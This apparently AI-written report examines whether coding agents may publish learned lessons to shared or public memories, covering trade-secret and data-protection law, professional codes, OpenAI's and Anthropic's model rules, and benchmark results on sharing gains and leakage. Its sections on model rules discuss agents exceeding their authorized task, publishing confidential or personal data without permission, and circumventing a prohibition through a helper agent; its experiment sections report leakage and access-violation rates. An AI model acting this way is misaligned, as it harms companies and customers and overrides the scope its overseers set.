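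When companies keep their failures secret, competitors have to repeat each other's mistakes. *Transforming the Pile of Junk* (Ferzacca, 2020) proposes a model for sharing this negative knowledge between competitors, based on earlier networks such as open-source software. Trade-secret law doesn't prevent this if the companies agree, because the owner of a secret may always disclose it.

### Confidentiality agreements reach further

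An employer can also protect information by contract, whether or not it is a trade secret, and the Uniform Act leaves such contracts to other law. Hrdy and Seaman (2024), in *Beyond Trade Secrecy*, studied 446 agreements, nearly all between employers and employees, that had become public in federal trade-secret cases. They recorded what each agreement covered and what it left out:

| Term | Share of the 446 agreements |
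|---|---|
| Protects "confidential" information | 97% |
| Forbids disclosure | 99% |
| Forbids unauthorized use | 88% |
| Has no exclusions for any type of information | nearly 40% |
| Excludes general skill, knowledge and experience | 4% |
| Has no time limit | 93% |

A typical confidentiality agreement bars a developer from disclosing much that trade-secret law doesn't protect. It may even cover lesson 1. The library is public, but nobody has reported the fault, so an exclusion for publicly known information doesn't clearly apply.

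Hrdy and Seaman acknowledge that the agreements in their sample, which all led to lawsuits, may differ from others. They also left out contracts between businesses, so the figures don't show what a consultancy promises its client. The cases date from the first year of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, between May 2016 and May 2017, long before developers had coding agents. They recorded no terms about software that reads or publishes on an employee's behalf, and agreements that old are unlikely to have included any.

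Confidentiality agreements written before coding agents existed are hard to apply to them. Read strictly, a ban on disclosure to third parties might forbid even sending code to the model's provider. An employer that supplies the agent has presumably authorized that, but not publishing what the agent learns. If the agreement doesn't mention either kind of disclosure, the developer has to guess what it allows.

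Courts usually enforce confidentiality agreements, but Hrdy and Seaman show that courts in several states have refused to enforce those that work like a ban on competing. They describe a securities trader whose agreement covered any information "used or usable" in trading securities, which would have kept the trader out of the profession for life. They argue that employers should have to justify any agreement that goes beyond trade secrets. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026) also argues for narrower enforcement. These arguments concern workers' freedom to change jobs, so they would help a developer who used general knowledge at a new company more than one whose agent had posted the old company's lessons online.

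### Personal data

Lesson 3 contains a customer's name and account number, which are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). To publish them, the company would need a legal basis, such as the customer's consent or a legitimate interest that the customer's own interests do not outweigh. It collected the details to handle payments, so without consent it would normally have to show that publication was compatible with that purpose. It would also have to inform the customer and publish no more than the purpose required. That last requirement alone would rule out the log line, because a lesson about a failed batch job doesn't need a customer's name. Replacing the name with a code may not be enough, because the regulation exempts only anonymous information, and the data are not anonymous if someone could reasonably link the code to the customer. If the agent published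 the line by accident, the company might have to notify the regulator within 72 hours. Trade-secret law doesn't remove these duties, because the European directive leaves people's data-protection rights intact.

### The five lessons

The table applies these rules to the payments company. It assumes a broad but enforceable confidentiality agreement and a company that takes ordinary precautions.

| Lesson | Trade secret? | Confidential by contract? | May the agent publish it? |
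|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fault in a public library | Usually not: anyone who runs the library can find it. | Possibly, if the agreement covers everything learned at work. | Yes, unless the agreement forbids it. |
| 2. The 15-second timeout | Doubtful: outsiders can't call the service, so the figure is worth little to them. | Yes. | Not without the company's consent. |
| 3. Customer's name and account number | Doubtful for one customer; a whole customer list can qualify. | Yes. | No. The company's consent would not be enough. |
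| 4. The failed redesign | The strongest candidate, as negative know-how. | Yes. | Not without the company's consent. |
| 5. Short commit messages | No: trivial. | Only under the broadest wording. | Usually, but it is personal data if it identifies the developer. |

Lesson 1 could be a trade secret in unusual circumstances. Under the comments to the Uniform Act, someone who learns how a product works through long and expensive study can have a trade secret in what they learn. A company might have a claim if it spent months tracing an obscure fault, kept quiet about it and gained an advantage from the fix. The fault in the example is unlikely to qualify because one agent found it during one repair.

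The contract provides most of the protection for lesson 2, but it generally binds only the parties to it. If the lesson spreads, the company could complain about its developer but would have little recourse against a stranger who copied the entry.

### Who answers for a disclosure

A coding agent can't be a defendant because the Uniform Trade Secrets Act applies only to human beings and legal or commercial entities. A court would have to attribute the disclosure to one of those. Under the United States Code, a person misappropriates a secret by disclosing it without express or implied consent while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was acquired under a duty of secrecy. No court appears to have applied this test to a lesson that a coding agent published.

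The **developer** meets the test by approving the public version of lesson 4 without the company's permission. If the agent published it under a setting the developer never saw, it is unclear whether the developer "disclosed" the design, though the developer still knew it was confidential. A claim under the confidentiality agreement may be easier to prove, because breach of contract usually doesn't depend on intent. European countries may limit the damages that employees owe if they acted without intent.

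If a coding agent shares an employer's own secret, the employer bears the loss. It may have no claim if it turned on public sharing, since that could amount to implied consent and would suggest that its precautions were poor. If the secret belongs to a client, the employer is the likely defendant, because a consultancy normally promises confidentiality in its own name and employers are generally liable for what their staff do in the course of their work.

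The legal position of the **agent's vendor** depends largely on its terms. If the vendor promised a business customer confidentiality and its product then posts the customer's design against instructions, the vendor may have broken both the contract and trade-secret law. If the terms contain no duty of confidence, the reasoning in *Trinidad* suggests that the trade-secret claim would fail. In an intermediate case, the product published the design only because a user had switched sharing on. The vendor could argue that the user made the disclosure and the product merely carried it out, but that argument is weaker if sharing was on by default.

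The host of a public commons usually has no contract with the company whose secret it receives. A trade-secret claim against the host would depend on whether it knew, or had reason to know, that the contributor owed a duty of secrecy. Two 2026 rulings in a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against OpenAI offer a partial comparison. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February because xAI had alleged theft by former employees but no misconduct by OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that Lin dismissed it again in June, holding that asking new hires about past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal secrets. By analogy, a host that invites agents to contribute what they have learned has not necessarily asked for anyone's secrets.

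That defense would weaken if the host kept serving the entry after a credible complaint from the company, because the host would then know where the entry came from. In the United States, the host might still invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from many claims over material that others provide. That protection would be less certain if the host's own software had rewritten the lesson, because the host would then have helped create it.

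A **reader who relied on the lesson in good faith** has the best position, because someone with no reason to suspect a breach has not misappropriated anything before receiving notice. Notice can change that if the information is still secret, but a court may consider what the reader has already invested. The comments to the Uniform Act cite a case in which a company had innocently spent $40,000 developing a secret before it learned of the breach, and the court granted no relief against it. Under the European directive, a court may in suitable cases let such a reader pay compensation, capped at what a license would have cost, instead of ordering the reader to stop.

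The company would also have to prove that the reader used the lesson. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* observes that the xAI case ended before the court considered how xAI could show that OpenAI had used its secrets. A shared memory that logs each retrieval should make such use easier to prove. A provenance record can also protect an honest reader. If it shows that someone at the source company approved the lesson, the reader has a reason to believe that the company consented, even if the approver had no authority to consent.

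## Whose permission is needed under professional codes and AI developers' rules

The person who approves a lesson may have no authority to release the information in it. Professional codes set out who must agree before engineers, lawyers or physicians pass on what they learned at work, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave. Most of these rules predate shared memories for agents, so applying them to such memories takes some interpretation.

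### What professional codes require of people

The 2018 Code of Ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) requires computing professionals to protect confidential information. The Software Engineering Code of Ethics, which ACM and the IEEE Computer Society adopted in 1999, contains a similar duty. Law and medicine have more detailed rules. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, govern lawyers, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors sets standards for the case reports that physicians publish.

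| Code | Duty | Exceptions | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM Code of Ethics | Protect confidential information, such as trade secrets and client data. | Evidence that someone has broken the law, an organization's rules or the Code, and then only to appropriate authorities. | Not stated. |
| Software Engineering Code | Keep private any confidential information gained in professional work. | Cases where secrecy conflicts with the law or the public interest. | Not stated for information. The client or employer must consent to any use of its property. |
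| Lawyers' Model Rules | Reveal nothing relating to the representation of a client. | Disclosures that the work itself requires, and seven listed cases, such as preventing a death or obeying a court order. | The client, by informed consent. |
| Medical editors' standards | Publish no details that identify a patient. | Details that are essential for scientific purposes, if the patient consents. | The patient, or a parent or guardian, in writing. |

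The two computing codes don't specify who can release an engineer from the duty. The natural reading is that only the party that entrusted the information to the engineer can. For the risk-scoring service's timeout, that party is the payments company, not the developer. The lawyers' rules explicitly require consent from the client, so neither the lawyer nor the firm can give it.

Lawyers also have separate rules for discussing a client's case with colleagues and with outsiders, and these suit shared memories well. Lawyers in one firm may discuss the case with each other unless the client has asked them to keep it to particular people. With outsiders, they may discuss it as a hypothetical if nobody listening is reasonably likely to work out who the client is or what the situation was. The general version of lesson 2 would pass this test because many companies run slow internal services, but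 the general version of lesson 4 would fail it if only a few companies had the kind of system it describes.

Physicians must get consent if there is any doubt that the patient will stay anonymous. If they alter details to disguise the patient, they must make sure the changes don't distort the scientific meaning. An agent can similarly distort a lesson when it removes details to make the lesson more general. If it left out that the risk-scoring service is slow only during batch processing, other agents might set needlessly long timeouts all day.

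Both computing codes require credit as well as confidentiality. Engineers should credit other people's work fully and take no undue credit. For lesson 1, this could mean linking to a forum post where the agent found half the answer. Crediting the developer is harder because a name can reveal an employer. The developer can decline credit but can't waive the company's confidentiality, so an entry that names the developer needs agreement from both. The medical editors refuse to list AI tools as authors because a tool can't take responsibility for the work. An entry signed only by an agent has a similar problem, since readers have nobody to ask if it turns out to be wrong.

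### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganized it around five values on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment when their instructions don't address a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the five values is care, which includes following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

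Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on fixed rules. It gives Claude factors to weigh, in the hope that Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out any rules Anthropic might have written. It also suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. Both companies therefore direct their models to standards much like those in the table.

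**Acting beyond the task.** An agent might want to publish lesson 1 because it would help many people. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* rules out that reason because benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for models to pursue on their own. The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) requires models to stay within an agreed scope, even if they think leaving it would benefit the user. The scope defines which sub-goals they may pursue, which side effects they may cause and when they must stop and ask. Anthropic likewise counts staying within the authorized task among the standards of a good professional.

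OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec required models to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and users could not override this rule. It listed changing external documents and sending tool requests that contain sensitive user data as side effects. Posting a lesson to a public collection does the first and may do the second. The new version makes the rule a default that users can explicitly override. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets this change. A clear instruction from the user to publish would now satisfy this particular rule.

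The new version also forbids models from getting around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action. An agent that may not publish a lesson therefore can't have a helper agent publish it, or put it in a team store that it knows another program copies to the public.

**Confidential information.** OpenAI now uses Nissenbaum's term, contextual integrity. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that information suitable for a private answer may be out of place in an email, a Slack message or a document. Loupia's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants, and the model must not reveal the pregnancy that the user mentioned in another conversation. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about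 hard cases. This example has that weakness when applied to lessons, because the colleagues don't need to know about the pregnancy, whereas strangers would save two days by reading about the failed redesign.

**Exceptions.** Under the Software Engineering Code, an engineer who finds a danger to the public must disclose it to appropriate people or authorities. An agent doesn't get the same exception. In 2025, OpenAI told its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. If an agent finds that the batch job is losing customers' money, it should tell the developer, who can decide whether the engineer's duty to disclose applies.

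Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have a rule for lessons that a model stores for other users' agents. KIberblick and Mowshowitz mention none in their accounts of OpenAI's new Spec, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude has none. OpenAI's new guidance on memory concerns what a model remembers about its own user, but some of it also applies to shared lessons. Under it, a model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, so permission to publish one lesson does not cover the next. The model should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, so an agent can't mark a lesson as approved just because the developer seemed pleased with it or because it predicts that the developer would agree.

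These are statements of intended behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Whose instructions count, and whose information it is

OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. It uses "developer" to mean a customer that builds a product on its models, such as the maker of a coding tool. The programmer at the payments company would usually be the user. Anthropic has a similar set of principals for Claude: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the users.

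Neither ranking lists employers separately. An employer that builds or configures the tool has the middle rank. Otherwise, the agent may learn of the employer's policies only through files in the project. Clients and customers have no rank, although Claude should give weight to the interests of people who aren't its principals.

The rankings determine whose instructions an agent follows, not who may release information. Publishing a lesson therefore requires both permission to release the information and permission for the agent to publish it. Lesson 1 may need only the second once the agent has reproduced the fault in fresh code, but the agent still shouldn't post it unasked, because its task was to repair the batch job. For lesson 3, the developer can tell the agent to publish, but neither the developer nor the employer can give permission on the customer's behalf.

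The table shows who can release each lesson if the developer is an employee and the batch job belongs to the payments company.

| Lesson | To the company's shared memory | To everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fault in a public library | The developer. | The developer, unless a policy or contract reserves the decision. |
| 2. The 15-second timeout | The developer, unless the team that runs the service restricts access. | The employer, for both the exact and the general version. |
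| 3. Customer's name and account number | Nobody: colleagues don't need it. | Only the customer, and the agent has no reason to ask. |
| 4. The failed redesign | The developer. | The employer, for both versions. |
| 5. Short commit messages | The developer. | The developer. |

A developer can consent for an employer only if the employer has given the developer that power. Permission to change the company's code doesn't include permission to publish what the agent learned from it. A sensible policy might let any engineer publish faults found in libraries but require a team lead's approval to publish general lessons about internal systems.

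If the batch job belongs to a client, the employer can't release the failed redesign either, unless its contract with the client allows it. Some contracts let a consultancy reuse general know-how, which might cover the general version of lesson 4 but not the design itself. If the employer has no authority to share something, the developer can't authorize sharing it.

### Installing a plugin and giving informed approval

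Suppose the developer installs a plugin, an add-on for the agent, whose description says that it contributes useful findings to a public collection. Installing it arguably counts as consent. OpenAI accepted in 2025 that a product's design can establish what a model may do. For example, if a user has selected automatic code changes, the model can edit the code without asking each time.

This is a fair argument that the developer allowed the agent to share, at least if the developer read the description. It is a much weaker argument that the developer allowed it to share particular lessons, because the developer installed the plugin before the agent had learned anything and couldn't have judged what it would share. The plugin may also publish the work of people who didn't install it. If one developer adds it to a project's shared configuration, colleagues' agents may start contributing too.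 An update could also add publishing to a plugin that everyone had installed only to search for answers.

In 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting the client's information into an AI tool that learns from its inputs, and said that a general clause in the contract with the client would not be enough. Installing a plugin resembles agreeing to such a clause, because both authorize disclosures that nobody has yet described.

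Under the lawyers' rules, consent is informed if the client has had an adequate explanation of the material risks and the reasonable alternatives. The medical editors also require that an identifiable patient see the manuscript. To meet both standards for the general version of lesson 2, an approval request would have to show:

- the exact public text beside the private version, so that the approver can see what the agent removed;
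- the audience, with a warning that other agents may copy the lesson before the company can withdraw it;
- any name or identifier that the entry would carry;
- the company's earlier public lessons that a reader could combine with this one, such as the one about its fraud-screening supplier;
- the alternative of keeping the lesson in the company's own memory;
- whose information it is, and why this approver may release it.

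A box with only the question "Share this insight?" contains none of this information. Most developers could judge the text themselves but would have to look up the company's earlier entries and whether they have the authority to approve sharing, so the software should show them both.

### When the developer and the employer disagree

Suppose the developer tells the agent to publish the general version of lesson 4, but the employer's policy forbids it. If the employer has configured the agent with that policy, the policy outranks the developer's request and the agent should decline. The policy's authority is less clear if it appears only in a project file. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, files have no authority of their own, but users implicitly give them some when they ask for work on a project. Users could presumably take that authority back, so on a literal reading, the developer could overrule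 the employer.

But the file is also evidence about who may release the information, and the developer's instruction can't change who has that authority. OpenAI's models should consider the likely wishes of third parties when they interpret a request. Claude should respect users' decisions about matters within their own purview, but the company's system design is outside the developer's purview. The agent should therefore decline to publish the lesson, explain which policy prevents it, and offer to store the lesson in the company's memory or draft a request for an exception. If the developer replies that a manager has agreed, the agent should ask for confirmation it can check, because it can't reliably take back a published lesson.

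If the policy tells agents to publish faults in public libraries but the developer says not to publish lesson 1, the employer's decision should prevail in the end, because the employer can direct the agent and has no confidentiality of its own to protect here. The agent should still wait before publishing, since the developer may know that the fault is in a client's modified copy of the library, or that the agent has misdiagnosed it. A short delay usually does less harm than a false or confidential entry. The agent should pass the objection to whoever runs the policy and tell the developer it has done so.

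The developer's refusal should be final only on personal matters, such as lesson 5 or the use of the developer's name. A company can decide to publish a library fault without publicly linking its employee to it.

### Asking about trivial public facts

Asking permission to share lesson 1 can seem absurd, since engineers report such faults without asking a manager each time. While the agent waits for an answer, other people may lose hours to the same problem. Frequent requests could also make the important ones less effective. OpenAI warned in 2025 that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically.

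One reply is that the agent may be wrong about what is trivial. The payments company's June lesson also described a fault in a public library, but it helped reveal a planned launch in Brazil. The bar association's ethics committee says that lawyers who write blogs may not reveal information about a client's case without consent, even if it is in a public record. That rule would be too strict for software, where users depend on each other's fault reports and most reports reveal little about whoever sent them.

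An employer can give permission for a whole class of lessons at once. It could let agents report any fault in a public library if they have reproduced it in fresh code, the report identifies no company or client, and the fault is not a security weakness. The agent would then ask only about exceptions. KIberblick describes an example from the new Model Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. A coding agent could similarly post routine faults but ask before posting one found in software for a country where the company doesn't yet operate.

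Where no employer has given such permission, asking still has a downside, mostly for strangers who will run into the same fault. The agent can reduce it by preparing a complete report, including an example that reproduces the fault, so that a developer who is free to publish it needs only a minute to check and send it.

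## Experiments on what is gained by sharing

Getting permission to share a lesson is worth the effort only if the lesson helps other people's agents. Researchers have tested whether it does since late 2025, using simulated users and standard sets of tasks. The most useful comparison is between shared and private memory, because an agent that keeps its own notes can already avoid repeating many of its mistakes.

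### Five users and seven agents

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed test, using CrossLearnBench, a benchmark they built to evaluate their memory system MIXUA. The benchmark takes tasks, mostly programming, from seven public collections and adds invented users with preferences and private facts. Five users worked with seven agents, which combined models from Anthropic and OpenAI with four harnesses. The user-agent pairs made 171 attempts in each of three rounds, and in later rounds the agents could read lessons from earlier ones.

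MIXUA's audience rule requires a lesson to be valid for its readers and safe to show them. To keep lessons safe, a language model first splits each trajectory into two parts. The reusable part contains the technical lesson, with a placeholder for any identifying detail, such as a file path that includes someone's name. The protected part contains facts about the user, such as their employer and working habits. A separate writer handles each part. The one that sees protected material can save entries only to that user's own memory, so MIXUA doesn't rely on a writer to recognize that its own entry is private.

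The writer judges whether a lesson is valid for other users or agents. An optional review after each round rereads the whole store, corrects the scope of misplaced entries and merges duplicates.

| Memory | Tasks passed in round 3 | Gain over no memory in rounds 2 and 3 | Gain on tasks tried before only by other users with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | | |
| Private to one user with one agent | 77.6% | 4.3 points | 1.6 points |
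| One user, all agents | 80.4% | 8.8 points | 3.3 points |
| One agent, all users | 78.6% | 5.1 points | 3.3 points |
| One store for everyone | 85.5% | 11.5 points | 8.9 points |
| MIXUA: all four scopes, with review | 89.8% | 16.3 points | 13.9 points |

The last column isolates the benefit of other people's experience. Private memory barely helps there because the pair has never seen the task. On tasks that the same pair had tried before, private memory gained 12.3 points and the best version of MIXUA gained 15.4. Sharing therefore adds most when someone else has already done a task that is new to the pair.

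In one case, an agent working for one user learned that file operations in the programming language Dart already raise the right kind of error, so a program should let that error through instead of creating its own. When another user later gave a different agent the same task, it failed all three runs without memory, with the same error message, and passed all three with the lesson.

This schedule favors sharing because about nine in ten attempts in the later rounds repeated a task from the first. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with tasks drawn at random from a pool of 546 over eight rounds. After the first round, nearly two-thirds of attempts were on tasks that nobody had tried. On these, private memory added 2.5 points, a single shared store 5.5 and MIXUA 10.1. These gains are a better guide to how sharing affects new work. The advantage of sharing was smaller in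 a third test, with 20 unfamiliar tasks and no further learning, where private memory added 6.2 points and a single shared store 8.0.

Each attempt with the best version of MIXUA cost about $3.43, compared with $0.30 without memory. The extra cost came mostly from the model calls that wrote the lessons. A version in which a coding agent wrote and reviewed the memory cost $1.22 and still passed 87.1% of tasks in round 3.

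### What happened to the planted private facts

Each invented user had nine identifying details, such as a social security number, and fourteen facts on topics like health and politics. Wang and colleagues decided which of the fourteen were private by giving each user a real person's answers to a 2014 Pew Research Center survey. They then left some of the facts in every task's working directory.

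Agents using the four main versions of MIXUA opened a planted file in 11% to 26% of attempts. Three of these versions exposed no planted facts to other users in about 18,000 checks each. The fourth did so four times (about 0.02% of checks), and adding the review removed those errors. In one attempt, an agent solving a programming puzzle opened a passport-renewal form and copied the holder's name, birth date and address into its trajectory. Other users later received the lesson about the puzzle without any of those details.

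Preferences leaked more often, with one user's preference appearing in another user's memory in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks. When the researchers fed protected material into a store that everyone using the same agent could read, the figure was 26.3%, which suggests that keeping protected material separate from shared material prevents much of the leakage.

The near-zero result for private facts has two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues looked for exact copies of the planted text in every check but used a model to look for paraphrases in only a fifth of them. The planted facts also had nothing to do with the tasks. An agent can easily leave a loan application out of a lesson about a software fault, or the customer's account number out of a lesson about the batch job. But it can't leave out the 15-second timeout and the failed redesign without losing what it learned.

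MIXUA's audience rule protects only individual users, so it also can't represent a secret that belongs to a team, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Its instructions treat technical detail as reusable and put anything not tied to one user or agent in the scope that everyone can read, so the failed redesign would probably end up there. That would be fine if all the users worked for the payments company, but on a platform that also served its competitors, MIXUA could share the design with them and still get a perfect privacy score. CI-Work, the benchmark of company workflows, is closer to the company's problem.

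### Sharing experience without sharing preferences

Hu and colleagues tested ShareMem, their system for pooling experience while each user's preferences stay in that user's own memory. They compared it with the same system with sharing turned off, so that each agent had only its own user's experience and preferences. Across four language models, sharing had these effects:

- On web navigation, agents got 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points more steps right.
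- On service tasks such as deliveries and travel, average success rose by 1.3 to 2.5 points.
- On coding, scores rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points out of 100.

The coding test, MemoryCode, measures whether an agent remembers and follows a user's coding instructions across many sessions, not whether a lesson helps it find a fault. So it isn't surprising that the user's own preferences mattered most. With Qwen 3.6-27B, the score was 2.6 without memory, 59.8 with the user's preferences and 66.4 with the user's own experience as well. Adding other people's experience raised it to 69.3.

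Hu and colleagues also tried letting agents look up other users' preferences, labeled with their source. Every model's average score was lower than with ShareMem on both the service and coding tests. On coding, three of the four models did worse than with no sharing. Some agents applied another user's preference even though the prompt identified their own user and told them not to. Storing the developer's preference for short commit messages where colleagues' agents can read it could therefore make those agents slightly worse, apart from the concern about the developer's privacy.

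The quality of the shared material mattered too. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations of web tasks with recordings of agents' own attempts, ShareMem lost 5.9 points and the version without sharing lost 1.5. That 4.4-point difference is about as large as the benefit of sharing on that test.

Larger collections didn't help either. On one set of coding dialogues, a store that only added entries grew to 462 entries and scored 62.7, while one that revised and merged entries had 40 and scored 69.3. These results are a reason not to publish every lesson an agent writes, even if none is confidential.

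### How much weaker models gain

The best-known claim for shared coding memory is that it lets a small model match a large one. Tablan, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Smarter Together* with Spark, a commercial memory service for coding agents. Three models wrote code for 1,000 data-science problems from the DS-1000 benchmark, with and without Spark's recommendations. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the code from 1 to 5.

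| Model | Without Spark | With Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, with 30 billion parameters | 4.23 | 4.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.50 | 4.91 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 4.78 | 4.83 |

The small model caught up, but the experiment doesn't show that shared experience was the reason. Spark's memory also contained about 34,000 pieces of public documentation, which the models couldn't search when they worked without that memory. Tablan and colleagues examined six problems that Qwen3-Coder had first solved badly. With documentation alone, it got full marks on three of them, and an agent can read public documentation without anyone sharing a lesson.

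The other three problems needed hints from experience, but no user had provided any. Instead, GPT-4o attempted the benchmark's problems, saw the reference solutions and then wrote the kind of advice a developer might give, so the hints were based on the answers to the test. The study also had no private-memory condition, and several of its authors work for the company that makes Spark.

A later test gives better evidence that one model can use another's lessons. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested Spark on simulated customer service at a bank. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked through 97 tasks and, after a failure, received the correct sequence of actions, which they could turn into a lesson. Each model then read the memory that the other had built. Mistral's success rate was 22.4 percentage points higher than without memory, and Sonnet's was 6.6 points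 higher. However, the lessons came from the same 97 tasks on which the models were tested, and many were prompted by corrections that someone had to supply. A coding agent gets such corrections only when tests or a developer reveal what went wrong.

MIXUA shows a similar pattern among newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex passed 62.0% of tasks without memory and gained 22.7 points with it, while Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code started at 92.1% and gained 3.3. Opus gained less partly because it had little room to improve. As models get better at public programming problems, lessons about those problems will probably be worth less. Lessons about the payments company's risk-scoring service should keep their value for longer, because no model can learn the service's real timeout from public text.

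### One set of instructions for everyone

Some systems store skills, which are files of instructions that an agent can load for a type of task. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight users over six days. Each night, the system collected their full trajectories, rewrote the shared skills and kept a new version only if it did better in a trial. Scores in four task categories rose by 6.3 to 11.8 points from the first day to the last.

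Ma and colleagues did not compare their results with private memory, so some of that gain might have come from users' own experience. They also reported no result for the benchmark's coding category. Uploading full trajectories would be a poor choice for the payments company, because the log line with the customer's details would go to the central store before anyone had decided what the lesson was.

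*FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) kept trajectories on each user's machine and sent only proposed changes to the skills. The tasks were mostly office work, such as planning production and checking accounts. With three users on the same model, average success was 45.8%, compared with 37.4% when each learned alone. With three different models, the average gain was about 6 points. The 44.4% improvement in the paper's summary comes from one model on one type of task. Some results got worse with sharing. For example, Kimi K2.5 fell from 75% to 50% on auditing a distribution center.

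Sending only the changes would keep the customer's log line out of the central store, unless the model copied it into a skill. It would not keep the failed redesign out, since a skill that warns against the redesign has to describe it.

In the full system, a central agent adapts each skill to the model that will use it. Yang and colleagues also tested a single library shared by all three models on five types of task, and the adapted skills did better by 9.8 to 12.2 points. Their figures for each type of task show that, compared with learning alone, the single library added nothing for Qwen and only about 7 points for GLM-5 and about 5 for Kimi. A public collection that gives every agent the same entry may therefore help less than the headline results suggest, particularly when the entry is a long procedure. A short fact, such as which release of a software package has a fault, should need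 less adaptation.

### A team's store or a public one

In these studies, between 3 and 100 simulated users shared a memory within one system, so the gains are better evidence for sharing within a team or company than for publishing to the world. None of the studies compared a company's shared memory with a public one.

Wang and colleagues varied the number of users in their experiment with random tasks. The table shows the gain over using no memory, in percentage points, from one run for each number of users.

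| Users | Private memory | One store for everyone | MIXUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 5.8 |

Sharing beat private memory at every group size, but sharing among 100 users worked no better than sharing among 5. The test can't show how a worldwide store would perform, because all the users drew on the same limited pool of tasks. In a real public store, additional users would bring problems that the first five had never met.

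ShareMem provides a more direct test of when outside experience helps. Hu and colleagues changed how much experience each user already had with the websites in the test:

- When users had none, sharing improved step success by 4.1 points.
- When their own experience covered about half the tasks, it improved by 1.3 points.
- When it covered nearly all of them, sharing made no real difference (a loss of 0.1 points).

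If companies behave like these users, a public commons would help a company most with tools that its own staff have rarely used. A large company whose engineers all work on the same systems might get most of the benefit from its internal store. A freelancer, or the first team to adopt a new library, would gain more from outsiders.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) argues that the value of sharing a memory depends on what it is about, and that memories about the environment agents have in common suit wider audiences. By contrast, the one new skill that SkillClaw adopted for creative tasks told agents to check the files in a particular temporary directory, which would be useless to anyone whose system didn't have that directory.

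By the same reasoning, sharing the exact timeout of the risk-scoring service with the public adds no benefit. Public sharing does help with the fault in the public library, because the first developer at a company to run into it has no colleague who already knows the answer. The benchmarks use fixed tasks and don't reproduce the days after a faulty release, when a public warning would be most useful, so they may underestimate how much a public commons could help with lessons of this kind.

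Of these two lessons, the one that strangers need most also reveals the least about the company. For the failed redesign, usefulness and confidentiality conflict, since a general version would reveal less but might also help less. None of the main experiments measured how much of its usefulness a lesson keeps when it is generalized, or how much publishing it harms the company it came from.

A fair test would give developers at several companies either private memory, a company store, or a company store plus a public commons, and follow their ordinary work through a few library releases. It would also have to include bad entries. Yang and colleagues assumed they could trust everyone who contributed skills, which is reasonable for three simulated users but not for a collection that anyone's agent can write to.

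## Experiments on what agents reveal

A shared store of lessons is safe only if the agents that write to it leave out what its readers should not learn. MIXUA leaked almost none of the private facts planted in its tests, but those facts were unrelated to the tasks. Other researchers have tested harder cases, in which the sensitive information is relevant to the question or mixed with what the reader needs. Agents often failed these tests, most of which concern personal facts rather than code.

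### One memory that many people can question

*GATEMEM* (2026), a benchmark from June, tests assistants whose single memory serves many people in a medical, office, education or household setting. An office episode has about 240 messages and events and 18 people, who add facts, correct them, change who may know what and ask the assistant to forget things. At certain points, one of them asks a question. The assistant knows who is asking and what the access rules are. The 2,218 questions across all four settings are of three kinds:

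- **Usefulness:** a person asks for something they are entitled to know, and the assistant has to answer fully.
- **Access control:** a person asks for more than they may know, and the assistant has to refuse or leave out the protected part.
- **Forgetting:** a person asks about something that a user told the assistant to delete, and the assistant has to reply that it has no such memory.

The overall score is *U* × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *F*), where *U* is the share of useful answers, *A* the rate of access violations and *F* the rate of forgetting failures. An assistant that refuses everything or tells everyone everything scores zero. The table gives some of the office results. With "full history", the model reads the whole record each time; with "search with access rules", it sees only retrieved passages and the rules that apply to them. Mem0 is a separate memory program.

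| Model and memory | Useful answers | Access violations | Forgetting failures | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, full history | 90.3% | 19.3% | 6.8% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, search with access rules | 79.9% | 15.8% | 13.1% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4, search with access rules | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 28.8% |
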